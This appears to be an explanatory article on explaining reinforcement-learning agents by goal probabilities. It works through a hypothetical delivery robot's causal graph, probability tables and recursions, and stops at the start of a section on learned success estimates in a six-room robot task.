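# Explaining reinforcement-learning agents by goal probabilities from a known causal graph

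## Agents, causal graphs and what counts as an explanation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Explainable reinforcement learning is the search for ways to tell people why such an agent acts as it does. One approach gives the probability that each possible action leads to a goal. Someone who also knows what causes what in the agent's surroundings can draw these relations as a graph and use it to calculate that probability from component probabilities that are easier to estimate.

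Suppose a delivery robot has to leave a parcel in a locked room. It can fetch a key first, or drive straight to the door, where somebody might let it in. It fetches the key, and a bystander asks why. An engineer might answer that the robot's software gives fetching the key a value of 4.1 and driving straight to the door a value of 2.7. A colleague might show the robot's camera image with the key cabinet highlighted as the region that most influenced the decision. A third answer would be that fetching the key has a 77% chance of success, compared with 36% for driving straight to the door.

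All three answers could be true of the same robot at once. The engineer's figures are Q-values, which measure expected reward. The lit-up image is a saliency map, which shows how strongly each part of the input affects the agent's output. The percentages are goal probabilities, which give the chance that an action will lead to the goal. Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, contrast two explanations a robot might give for turning left: the Q-value of going left is -0.181, or going left has a 73.6% probability of reaching the goal. Some psychological research supports their preference for the percentage. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, cite the psychologist Bertram Malle's estimate that around 70% of everyday explanations of behaviour refer to what the person intended. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) likewise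 holds that people tend to look for end-goals and desires more than for the features that triggered a single action.

### States, rewards and Q-values

The usual mathematical model for such an agent is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in a state s (for the robot, its position, its battery charge and whether it has the key) and takes an action a. It receives a reward r, a single number, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The agent's policy π is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The policy may fix one action per state or give each action a probability.

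Rewards that come later count for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less: with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps later counts as 0.9³, or about 0.73. The Q-value of an action is then the discounted future reward that the agent expects from taking that action in a state and following its policy afterwards. Q-values obey a recursive rule, the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

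In words, an action is worth the reward it brings at once, plus the discounted average worth of whatever the agent does next. The average E runs over the states s′ that may follow and over the actions a′ that the policy may pick there. For the best possible policy, the average over next actions gives way to the best of them:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)]

Once an agent has learned good estimates of these values, it takes the action with the highest estimate, except when it is deliberately exploring.

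The number is close to useless to the bystander in the corridor. Cruz and colleagues observe that Q-values have meaning in terms of the reward function, but not necessarily in terms of the task. Doubling every reward would double every Q-value without changing the robot's behaviour, so an outsider cannot interpret "4.1" without knowing the reward scheme. A Q-value also combines many possible futures into one figure. In an example from Yau and colleagues, an agent can go up or down, and either branch ends in a reward of 2 if the agent plays it well. Both actions have a Q-value of 2, so nobody can tell from that value which ending the agent is heading for.

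Q-values can also rank actions differently from their chances of success. Suppose the robot earns 1 for a delivery and 0 for everything else, with γ = 0.9. A slow route always delivers on the tenth step, so its Q-value is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. A short cut delivers on the second step half of the time and otherwise never, so its Q-value is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The robot takes the short cut, although the slow route is twice as likely to succeed. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) interprets discounting as a 1 − γ chance at every step that the agent permanently enters a state without reward. Under this interpretation, 0.39 and 0.45 are success probabilities for a robot with a one-in-ten chance of breaking down at each step, but the real robot may be much more reliable than that.

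Translating Q-values into percentages does not always help, either. In a shooting game against a swarm of aliens, *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Introspection in a Non-episodic Task* (2021) reports average Q-values between 6.85 and 7.15 across the actions and calls them meaningless as an explanation of behaviour. The corresponding success probabilities ranged from 0.678 to 0.688. A layperson can at least read these, but a difference of one percentage point does little to explain why the agent preferred one action to another, and the paper does not settle how much such figures help non-experts.

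Which explanation helps depends partly on what the listener already knows. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a man who has lung disease and lives beside a waste incinerator. Someone who knows his address needs to hear what the incinerator's particles do to lungs, while someone who knows about the particles needs to hear where he lives. "77% against 36%" suits a listener who knows what the robot is trying to do but not how its rewards work, as is the case for most people who meet a robot in a corridor.

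### Causal graphs, and seeing against doing

A causal graph is a diagram with one node per variable and arrows that run from direct causes to their effects. It is a directed acyclic graph (DAG): following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, use sailors and scurvy:

eating fruit → vitamin C → scurvy

A variable's parents are its direct causes. Vitamin C intake is a parent of scurvy here, but eating fruit is not, because fruit protects sailors only through its vitamin C.

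Behind each node stands a structural equation, a function that gives the variable's value from its parents and a noise term for everything the model leaves out. If the noise terms are independent of one another, then a variable's parents carry all the information that its other predecessors have about it. The joint distribution of all the variables then breaks up into a product with one factor per variable:

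P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = P(V₁ | parents of V₁) × … × P(Vₙ | parents of Vₙ)

For the sailors:

P(fruit, vitamin C, scurvy) = P(fruit) × P(vitamin C | fruit) × P(scurvy | vitamin C)

Each factor is a conditional probability table, which lists the probabilities of a variable's values for every combination of its parents' values. If all three variables are yes-or-no, the tables need five numbers, while the full joint distribution needs seven. The difference grows quickly with the number of variables. For twenty yes-or-no variables with at most three parents each, the tables need at most 160 numbers, while the full distribution needs more than a million.

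The robot example can take the same form, with the robot's choice in place of the fruit, holding the key in place of the vitamin C, and a delivered parcel in place of scurvy. The tables then give how often the robot gets the key when it goes for it and how often a robot with a key delivers the parcel, both of which can be learned from experience.

An arrow in a causal graph means more than a correlation, and the difference matters when somebody intervenes. P(scurvy | fruit) is the probability of scurvy among sailors who happened to eat fruit, while P(scurvy | do(fruit)) is the probability of scurvy if every sailor had to eat it. To calculate the second, we replace the equation that normally determines who eats fruit with "fruit = yes" and leave every other equation unchanged.

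The probability of an outcome given an observed action can differ greatly from its probability when the action is imposed. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic with two treatments, 0 and 1, and patients whose ages are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to everyone aged 0.8 or above and treatment 1 to everyone else. Patients on treatment 0 recover if their age is below 0.4. The cut-off for treatment 1 is lower by an amount the paper leaves as a variable; suppose the cut-off is 0.2. The clinic's records would then show that nobody on treatment 0 recovered, since all of those patients were too old, and that a quarter of those on treatment 1 did. But 40% of patients would recover if everyone got treatment 0, compared with 20% if everyone got treatment 1. Age is a confounder, a common cause of the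 action and the outcome, and someone who saw the records without the ages would wrongly conclude that treatment 1 is better.

A reinforcement-learning agent is usually better placed than that onlooker, because it chooses its own actions. Bareinboim and colleagues show with an inventory-management example that when an agent picks its action from the observed state alone, the probability of the next state given the state and the action is the same whether one observes the action or performs it. No hidden factor can then influence both the action and the next state. Explanations drawn from an agent's own experience can rely on this result, but only if the explainer accounts for everything the agent's policy responds to. In logs of somebody else's decisions, hidden factors may have influenced both the decisions and their outcomes.

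The same authors distinguish imagining from seeing and doing. An example of imagining is asking whether this parcel, on this particular afternoon, would have arrived if the robot had driven straight to the door. Answering a question about one past run requires the structural equations with their noise terms, not just probability tables, so that the imagined run can keep the same chance events as the real one.

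### What a goal probability leaves unsaid

A sub-goal is an intermediate condition on the way to the final goal, such as holding the key. A goal probability is the chance that a goal or sub-goal is reached, given the state, the action taken and the policy that the agent follows afterwards. With a time limit of H steps it reads:

P(goal within H steps | s, do(a), then π)

People tend to leave out the end of that expression, which gives the later policy and the deadline. The sentence that Cruz and colleagues propose, with its 73.6%, leaves out both, understandably, since a bystander wants a short answer. But the number is incomplete without them. With no deadline, the slow route above succeeds 100% of the time and the short cut 50%. If the parcel has to arrive within five steps, the slow route never succeeds and the short cut still succeeds 50% of the time, so the short cut becomes the better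 choice. The later policy matters just as much, because a robot that fetches the key and then wanders about will deliver few parcels. The 77% applies to fetching the key and then carrying on as this robot does, so retraining the robot may change it even if the building, the key and the door stay the same.

Yau and colleagues account for both conditions when they define their target quantity as the probability of a future state n steps ahead, given the current state, the action and the policy.

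Explaining an action by its chance of achieving a sub-goal can mislead, because the action most likely to achieve the sub-goal may not be the one most likely to achieve the goal. For example, if the most reliable way to get a key is a long drive that drains the battery, "95% chance of getting the key" may be a poor reason to choose that drive, even though it sounds strong.

### Accurate, causally valid, faithful

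Suppose the state, the deadline and the later policy are settled, and the robot's display shows 77%. Three questions remain about accuracy, causal validity and faithfulness. The number is accurate if robots in this position that fetch the key deliver about 77 times in 100. It is causally valid if it gives the effect of fetching the key, rather than only a correlation with it. The explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the robot's choice.

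Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the other two. The clinic's recovery rates, 0% and 25%, accurately describe the patients who got each treatment, but they are misleading as a guide to the treatments' effects. For the robot that prefers the short cut, "50% against 100%" is accurate and causally valid, but it cannot be the reason for the choice, since the robot took the action with the lower figure. It actually chose by discounted reward. Conversely, suppose a robot is built to compare stored success probabilities and take the highest, and a bad training run leaves it with 77% where the true rate is 50%. "I chose this because I put its chances at 77%" would then faithfully report the robot's reason, even though the estimate is false.

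An unfaithful explanation is hardest to spot when the action with the highest Q-value also has the highest chance of success. The explanation then fits the choice, but the fit is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a robot that had never represented success could have chosen the same way. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition in which Oana-Maria Camburu warns against confusing a faithful explanation with a correct argument for solving the task, since such an argument exists independently of how the model decides.

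Much of the vocabulary here comes from research on language processing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate faithfulness from plausibility, meaning how convincing people find an explanation, and complain that many authors blur the two. The worst case they describe is a judge who sees a program's forecast of reoffending with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation. They also explain why users' satisfaction or success is not evidence of faithfulness. In an invented example, a system highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Similarly, a user study can show that people like a robot's percentages, or work better with them, without showing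 whether the percentages reflect the robot's reasons.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that strict faithfulness is attainable and prefer to grade explanations by how faithful they are. That seems sensible, but grading requires a way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions.

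Causal language makes it particularly easy to confuse what causes changes in the environment with the agent's reasons for acting. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey that includes some experiments, calls for a method that identifies which features of the state "truly matter for decisions". The method it proposes learns a causal model of how the environment moves from one state to the next, then scores each feature by how much a small change in it alters the next state. The score leaves out the agent's policy, so a feature could score highly even if the agent ignores it completely. The paper also finds that its explanations vary 82% less between neighbouring states than random ones do. That is a low bar, and it doesn't test which features the agent used either. The method may describe the environment well, but the paper presents that description as an explanation of the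 agent's decisions.

### "Post-hoc", and where goal probabilities belong

A post-hoc explanation is produced after an agent has been trained. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts it with an intrinsic explanation, where the policy is readable by design, for instance as a set of rules. Neither term specifies whether the explanation is causal. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, replay a trained agent's episodes, estimate from them how the features of the game affect one another, and draw a causal graph, so their explanation is both post-hoc and causal. They also list the action influence model, a causal model that labels each arrow with the action that activates it, among post-hoc work, and later call it inherently interpretable. Both descriptions can be true, because "post-hoc" refers to when the explanation is produced and "inherently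 interpretable" to whether people can read the model behind it.

Whether an explanation is post-hoc or inherent does not settle whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg treat inherent interpretability as a claim that needs checking like any other, and recall that researchers took attention weights in neural networks to be self-explanatory until tests cast doubt on them. Yau and colleagues prove, using the example of the two branches worth 2 each, that when several policies are equally good, nobody can in general recover from an agent's Q-values alone which future the agent expected. Running the trained robot a thousand times and counting the deliveries is still a sound post-hoc way to get an accurate goal probability. That count describes what the robot brings about, which may differ from the expectations that went into the Q-values during training.

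Saulières sorts more than 250 papers, published up to 2024, by how they explain and by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action. Explanations of single actions split into two large families, feature importance and expected outcomes. Feature importance methods point to the parts of the state behind a choice. They appear in 54 works, 32 of which use saliency maps. Expected outcomes methods justify an action by what it should lead to, and they appear in 31 works. Of these, 16 describe future states, including four that Saulières files under "probability" and five under "causal lens". The lit-up camera image therefore belongs to feature importance and the 77% to expected outcomes.

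Only 55 of the 238 papers that the survey counts as squarely within the field compare their explanations with those of another method. The two groups most relevant to goal probabilities on a causal graph, the group of four works and the group of five, have no paper in common.

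## A delivery robot with a known graph: calculating the goal probabilities

The delivery robot is a hypothetical example with invented probabilities, and the arithmetic is simple enough to check by hand. The robot still has to leave a parcel in a locked room, but it can now either fetch the key or force the door, so the outcome no longer depends on whether somebody lets it in.

Five variables describe a run. The battery B is high or low, and the action A is to fetch the key or to force the door. The other three are yes-or-no variables: whether the robot gets the key (K), whether the door opens (D) and whether the parcel arrives (G, for goal). The arrows are:

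B, A → K

K, A → D

D, B → G

The battery matters twice, because the robot has to drive to the key cabinet and later carry the parcel across the room behind the door. The missing arrows are assumptions too. By leaving out an arrow from B to D, we assume that a robot with a low battery pushes at the door as hard as one with a high battery, and by leaving out one from A to G, we assume that an open door is equally useful however it came to be open. In *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks*, Heckerman (1996) recommends building such a graph by drawing arrows from causes to their immediate effects, which he says gives a valid network in almost all cases.

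Each of the last three variables has a conditional probability table with four entries:

| Variable | Direct causes | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Key | fetch, high battery | 0.9 |
| Key | fetch, low battery | 0.5 |
| Key | force, either battery level (two entries) | 0 |
| Door opens | fetch, with key | 0.95 |
| Door opens | fetch, without key | 0 |
| Door opens | force, without key | 0.4 |
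| Door opens | force, with key | never arises |
| Delivery | door open, high battery | 0.9 |
| Delivery | door open, low battery | 0.6 |
| Delivery | door shut, either battery level (two entries) | 0 |

### From the tables to a goal probability

To find the effect of an action, the explainer sets A to the chosen value and leaves every other table as it was, as with the sailors' fruit. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, call the result a truncated network. The explainer then fixes the battery level, multiplies the remaining tables together and adds up the results over the variables that nobody has asked about, here the key and the door:

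P(G = yes | B = b, do(A = a)) = Σ over k and d of P(k | b, a) × P(d | k, a) × P(G = yes | d, b)

The sum has four terms, one for each combination of key and door. For fetching, three are zero, because the door stays shut without a key and the parcel never arrives if the door is shut. With a high battery, that leaves 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.7695. Forcing the door never yields a key, so its only non-zero term is the one with no key and an open door, 1 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. These are the 77% and 36% that the bystander heard. With a low battery, fetching succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.285 and forcing with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

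Schulte and Poupart show that the explainer can skip the truncation if it conditions on all the direct causes of the action. For a robot that looks only at its battery before choosing, this means conditioning on the battery level. An unobserved cause of the action could still distort the result.

The sum can take a lot of computation on larger graphs. Heckerman notes that exact calculation in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, and so is even approximate calculation, so no known method is fast on every graph. The difficulty comes from loops in the graph when the direction of the arrows is ignored. The robot's graph has such a loop, from battery to key to door to delivery and back to battery, but its sum has only four terms and is still easy to calculate.

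### "Why" and "why not"

The simplest answer to "Why did the robot fetch the key?" is to compare the goal probabilities, 77% against 36%. A listener may also want to know where the difference comes from, and the graph can be used to identify the sub-goal responsible.

The key looks like the obvious candidate, since fetching obtains it 90% of the time and forcing never does. But a robot that forces the door doesn't need a key, so its 0% is no disadvantage. The door is a better choice. Both routes pass through it, and once the battery level is known, the action affects delivery only through the door. Fetching opens the door with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 and forcing with probability 0.4. After that, the robot delivers with probability 0.9 in either case. The difference at the door therefore accounts for the whole difference in the goal probabilities:

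(0.855 − 0.4) × 0.9 = 0.4095 = 0.7695 − 0.36

So a fuller answer would be "Fetching the key opens the door 86% of the time, and forcing it works 40% of the time. Once the door is open, the robot delivers 90% of the time either way." The answer to "Why not force the door?" would be that forcing opens the door only 40% of the time, which would cut the chance of delivery from 77% to 36%. In other graphs, the explainer can look for the earliest sub-goal that every path of arrows from the action to the goal passes through, then check that the rest of the route has the same chance of success under both actions.

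With a low battery, the same comparison gives 47.5% against 40% at the door and 29% against 24% for the delivery. "Fetching was the better choice" is still true, but it explains little about a run that will probably fail. The listener learns more from a comparison of battery levels. With a full charge, fetching would succeed 77% of the time. The tables show that a low battery lowers the chance of getting the key from 0.9 to 0.5 and the chance of finishing the delivery behind an open door from 0.9 to 0.6. The listener may well then ask why the robot cannot recharge first.

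None of this shows that the robot chose by comparing goal probabilities, and agents often have good reasons to choose in other ways. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, imagine somebody who remembers on the day of a concert that it is in another city. Hiring a business jet almost guarantees arriving on time, while a regular airline means a connection that the traveller may miss. The sensible traveller still takes the airline, because missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket.

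### Filling in the tables by counting

The robot's probabilities came from nowhere, but an engineer with a real robot could estimate them from records. Suppose the engineer logs 80 runs, 20 for each combination of battery level and action:

| Battery and action | Runs | Keys | Doors opened | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, fetch | 20 | 18 | 17 | 16 |
| Low, fetch | 20 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| High, force | 20 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
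| Low, force | 20 | 0 | 8 | 5 |

The simplest estimate of a table entry is the fraction of runs that succeeded. The robot tried to get the key with a high battery in 20 runs and succeeded in 18, so the estimate is 0.9. This estimate is unreliable when there are few runs, since three successes in three runs would give a probability of 1, and it is undefined (0/0) when there are none.

The usual remedy is to start with a prior distribution, a description of which values seem plausible before any data come in. For a yes-or-no variable, the convenient choice is a Beta distribution. Heckerman explains it with a thumbtack that may land on its head or on its point. If the prior is Beta(α, β) and h of N throws come up heads, the distribution after the throws is Beta(α + h, β + N − h), and the probability of heads on the next throw is its mean:

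(α + h) / (α + β + N)

The uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, is Beta(1, 1). It has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the records. For the key, 18 successes in 20 runs give Beta(19, 3), with a mean of 19/22, or about 0.86. Given this prior and these runs, the true value has a 95% chance of lying between 0.70 and 0.97. The robot's display might show only "86%", without this wide range.

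According to Heckerman, the engineer can update each entry separately if no values are missing from the records and the engineer's beliefs about the entries were independent of one another before seeing the records. Gutmann (2022), in *Pen and Paper Exercises in Machine Learning*, works through the calculation for fully observed graphs of yes-or-no variables.

The graph also tells the engineer which runs to pool. The chance that a key opens the door does not depend on the battery, so the engineer can combine both battery levels: 27 doors opened in 28 attempts. The last leg does not depend on how the door came open, so with a high battery there were 23 deliveries from 25 open doors. With a uniform prior on each entry, the goal probability for fetching with a high battery is:

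19/22 × 28/30 × 24/27 ≈ 0.72

Multiplying the means is valid here because the estimates of the three entries are independent. The result has a standard deviation of about 0.08, so it is consistent with the true value of 0.77.

The graph hardly improves on counting deliveries directly for fetching with a high battery. Direct counting, with 16 deliveries in 20 runs and a uniform prior, gives a probability of 0.77 with a standard deviation of 0.09. The graph helps more for forcing with a high battery, because pooling doubles the number of attempts on the door from 20 to 40. This reduces the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.07, about as much as doubling the number of runs would.

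When the battery is low, the tables estimated from these records give a goal probability of 0.28 for fetching and 0.24 for forcing, but the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.08. Eighty runs are therefore too few to show which action is better. The engineer would need more than ten times as many to detect the true gap of 0.045 with any confidence. An explanation that reported "28% against 24%" without an interval would present a difference that could easily be due to chance as a reason for the robot's choice.

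Priors also need care, because a uniform prior on each table makes the goal unlikely before any data. It gives the robot a 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 chance of fetching the key, opening the door and delivering the parcel. This is partly why the estimate was 0.72 when 80% of the runs had succeeded. With a chain of ten sub-goals, the starting probability would be below one in a thousand. *Learning discrete Bayesian networks with hierarchical Dirichlet shrinkage* (2025) describes the parameters of such priors as "prior cell counts" and warns that setting them all equal can make the estimates brittle.

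The prior matters most where data are missing. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) points out that as a variable gains parents, some combinations of their values may never appear in the records, which leaves the fraction undefined. The robot's tables have one such entry, for forcing the door with a key in hand. A uniform prior would fill it with 0.5. That does no harm while the combination never arises, but if somebody reprogrammed the robot to try it, the robot would be using a probability that no data support.

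### What the graph saves

The three tables have 12 entries. Without the graph, the engineer would need the probability of each of the eight combinations of key, door and delivery, for each of the four combinations of battery and action. The last of the eight probabilities follows from the other seven, so the full table would have 4 × 7 = 28 free parameters. Of the 12 entries, five are zero for physical reasons and one covers a case that never arises, so the engineer has to estimate only six.

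This saving depends on the graph being right to omit the missing arrows. Suppose that a robot with a high battery forces the door 60% of the time and one with a low battery only 20%. If the engineer pools equal numbers of runs at both levels, the estimate will be 0.4, as before, and the calculated chance of delivery with a high battery will be 0.36. The true figure is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. More data would make the engineer more confident in the wrong answer. The engineer could find the mistake by comparing the two battery levels before pooling them. In the 80 runs above, the robot forced the door 8 times in 20 at each level, which is consistent with the graph.

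### When sub-goal probabilities may not be multiplied

Because 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 gives the right answer when the battery level is known, it is tempting to multiply sub-goal probabilities in general. Suppose the explainer cannot see the battery, and that high and low are equally likely whichever action the robot takes. The correct goal probability for fetching is the average of the two complete answers:

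½ × 0.7695 + ½ × 0.285 ≈ 0.527

Averaging each stage separately and then multiplying the averages gives a delivery probability that is almost three percentage points too low. Fetching opens the door with an average probability of ½ × (0.855 + 0.475) = 0.665, and an open door leads to a delivery with an average probability of ½ × (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.75. Their product is 0.499.

The mistake is using 0.75, which would be correct only if the battery were high in half of the runs where the door opens. A high battery also helps the robot get the key, so when the robot goes for the key and the door opens, the battery is high in 64% of runs. The chance of delivery in these runs is therefore 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.6 ≈ 0.793, and 0.665 × 0.793 gives the correct 0.527. Multiplying the two probabilities works if the second comes from runs that began in the same way, took the same action and reached the sub-goal.

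For forcing the door, the shortcut gives the right answer, 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30, because the battery has no influence on whether the door gives way. The shortcut therefore underestimates fetching the key but not forcing the door, which is a problem for an explanation meant to compare them. In a more extreme case, a robot with a high battery always gets the key, opens the door and delivers, while one with a low battery never gets the key and could not finish the delivery anyway. Fetching then succeeds half of the time, but the shortcut gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If forcing opens the door 60% of the time at either battery level, the shortcut gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for forcing, so forcing appears better than fetching when it is actually worse.

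Taking the second probability from pooled records does not solve the problem. If the robot fetches in half of its runs and forces in the other half, regardless of the battery, about 77.7% of open doors lead to a delivery. Using that figure for both actions gives 0.517 for fetching and 0.311 for forcing, so now both are wrong. Both values would also change if the robot began to fetch more often.

Multiplying probabilities is safe if we use the worst case for each stage, though the answer is less precise. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) divides a task among separately trained subsystems. In its labyrinth example, each subsystem crosses one room, some rooms contain lava, and the whole system has to reach the exit with a probability of at least 0.95. Each subsystem must achieve its minimum success probability from every state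 in which it may start, not just on average. Neary and colleagues prove that the chance of success calculated from these minimums is a lower bound on the true chance. For the delivery robot, the worst cases are 0.475 for opening the door by fetching the key and 0.6 for the last leg. Their product, 0.285, is a guaranteed minimum for any mixture of battery levels. This guarantee is true, unlike the answer of 0.499, but it is far below 0.527.

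### Goals that take many steps

So far, a run has consisted of one decision and its consequences. Real agents make many decisions, and the variables influence one another in cycles. For example, the battery level affects where the robot drives, and driving affects the battery level. A directed acyclic graph cannot contain such a cycle, so the modeller copies every variable for each time step, which produces a dynamic Bayesian network. The battery level at step 1 then influences the position at step 2, which influences the battery level at step 3, and the arrows always run forward in time.

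*Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a system administrator who looks after a ring of computers and can reboot one per time step. Whether a computer works at the next step depends on its own state, the state of one neighbour and the administrator's action. A working computer that nobody reboots keeps working with probability 0.95 if its neighbour works and 0.475 if the neighbour has failed. The same probabilities apply at every step, so unrolling the graph over a hundred steps adds no new numbers to estimate. With ten computers and no reboot, the probability tables need 40 entries, whereas a full list of transition probabilities between the network's 1,024 states would need more than a million.

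For a goal such as "the robot gets the key at some point", the modeller adds a variable that switches from 0 to 1 when the robot first reaches the goal and then stays at 1. This is necessary because the robot might pick up the key at step 3 and drop it at step 7, so the probability that it holds the key at step 10 is not the probability that it has picked up the key by then. Kolobov and colleagues achieve the same effect with absorbing goal states, which the system never leaves.

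The goal probability then follows from a recursion. Let hₙ(s) be the probability that the agent reaches the goal within n steps from state s if it follows policy π, and let hₙ(s, a) be the same probability if it takes action a first. With no steps left, h₀(s) is 1 if the flag is already set and 0 otherwise. With n steps left and the flag not yet set, action a leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and from there the agent has n − 1 steps to succeed. By the Markov property, its chances from s′ do not depend on how it got there. Averaging over the possible next states gives:

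hₙ(s, a) = Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × hₙ₋₁(s′)

hₙ(s) = Σ over a of π(a | s) × hₙ(s, a)

States with the flag set keep the value 1. The quantity hₙ(s, a) is the goal probability with an explicit deadline and an explicit policy for later actions.

This is the Bellman equation with a discount factor of 1 and a single reward of 1, given when the flag switches. The total reward of a run is then 1 if the agent reached the goal and 0 if it didn't, so the average total reward is the probability of success. *Parameter-Independent Strategies for pMDPs via POMDPs* (2018) states this equality as a standard result that holds for any policy.

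The calculation must leave out discounting, because discounting led the robot to prefer a risky short cut to a slow but certain route. Choosing different rewards does not solve this problem in general. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) cites a proof by Alur and colleagues that no translation of "reach the goal" into discounted rewards always preserves the best policy.

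Without a discount or a deadline, the recursion may not determine the goal probability. If a robot drives around a corridor forever, the recursion for its state reduces to h(s) = h(s), which any number satisfies, although its true chance of delivery is zero. Kolobov and colleagues observe the same problem when they look for the policy with the highest goal probability, where the equations can have several solutions but only one is right. Chang and Bansal exclude regions where the agent could remain forever without finishing, or collapse each such region into a single state. For a fixed policy, the explainer can instead start from h₀ and increase n step by step, which gives the circling robot a probability of zero at every n.

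The other obstacle is the number of states, which doubles with every yes-or-no variable. Guestrin and colleagues point out that the calculation can still be hard with compact tables, because an exact value function generally needs one number for each state. They use approximations instead, on problems with more than 10⁴⁰ states. A goal probability is a value function, so it has the same difficulty. An explainer who needs the probability for only one state and two actions can instead use the tables to simulate a few thousand runs and count the successes.

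### Why the tables outlast the policy

A second attempt at the door is enough to show how much the later policy matters. Suppose that a robot with a high battery fails to open the door and returns to its starting point with a low battery and no key. It may then give up or try once more, and a failure after the door has opened still ends the run. For a robot that forces the door first, the recursion gives:

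h(high, force) = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × h(low)

Here h(low) is 0 if the robot gives up, 0.24 if it forces the door again and 0.285 if it fetches the key. If the robot fetches the key first, it fails to open the door with probability 0.145, so its goal probability is 0.7695 + 0.145 × h(low).

| After a failed first attempt, the robot | Fetch first | Force first |
|---|---|---|
| gives up | 0.770 | 0.360 |
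| forces the door | 0.804 | 0.504 |
| fetches the key | 0.811 | 0.531 |

The chance of success after forcing the door first ranges from 36% to 53%, although the door, the battery and the first action are the same in all three rows. If the robot plans to try again, reporting 36% understates its chance of success.

Suppose an engineer has recorded thousands of runs of a robot that forces the door twice, and a separate set of runs in which robots fetched the key at each battery level. The records show a success rate of about 50% for forcing first. If the engineer then reprograms the robot to fetch the key on its second attempt, the 50% no longer applies, and the new rate can't be calculated from it alone. The engineer can use the one-step tables to calculate the new rate, 53%, before running the reprogrammed robot.

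This is because the probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of the agent's choices, π(a | s), and the environment's responses, P(s′ | s, a). A new policy changes only the π factors. Bareinboim and colleagues describe the environment as a collection of autonomous mechanisms, which leave certain relations unchanged when something else in the system changes. A lock's response to a key is one such mechanism, and it doesn't depend on the robot's policy. A recorded success rate, by contrast, is a sum over whole runs, and every term includes the old policy's choice probabilities.

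Other long-range predictions have the same limitation. The successor representation summarises which states an agent will visit in the long run, and it lets a modeller calculate a policy's value under any new reward function without further learning. But *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, lists dependence on a given policy as one of the method's two main limitations. *Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction* (2020) proposes a learned model that predicts far ahead in a single jump, which it also describes as conditioned on the policy. Both methods can be adapted to a new goal more easily than to a new policy.

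For agents built from separately trained subsystems, Neary and colleagues estimate how often each subsystem completes its own sub-task, then reuse the subsystems and their probabilities in new tasks. In one experiment, they used this method to predict correctly, without taking any steps in a new environment, that a new combination of subsystems would meet its required success probability there. The probabilities remain valid because each subsystem's policy stays fixed while the order in which the subsystems are used changes. Retraining a subsystem would make its estimated success rate out of date, like the robot's 50%.

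Small errors in one-step tables build up over many steps. Suppose a task consists of 50 steps, each of which succeeds with probability 0.98, and the engineer's table says 0.99. The calculated goal probability is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, while the true one is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. A new policy can increase the errors by leading the robot into situations that the old one rarely visited, where the tables are based on a few runs or on the prior alone. An agent that learns its success rates directly avoids multiplying 50 estimates, but it has to relearn those rates whenever its policy changes.

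## A robot in six rooms: learning the chance of success without a graph

The delivery robot's percentages came from a graph and a set of probability tables. Cruz and colleagues estimate a robot's chance of success without a graph. Their robot keeps one number for each state and action, P(success | s, a), which it learns from experience or calculates from its Q-values, so it needs no model of what happens between the action and the goal.

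Their main test uses a simulated building with six rooms. The robot starts in room 0 and has to reach a table in room 5. Two symmetric routes lead there, each through two intermediate rooms, so the shortest run takes three moves. In each room, the robot can go left, go right or stay. The four intermediate rooms also have exits from the building, and taking one ends the run in failure because the robot cannot come back. The reward is 1 for reaching room 5 and −1 for leaving the building. Cruz and colleagues trained 20 agents for 300 runs each, with a discount factor of 0.9, and report averages over the agents.

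### Three estimates of the same chance

The memory-based method counts. One counter goes up each time the robot takes an action in a given state. When a run reaches the goal, a second counter goes up for every state and action that the robot passed through on the way. The estimate is the ratio of the two:

P(s, a) = successful visits to (s, a) / all visits to (s, a)

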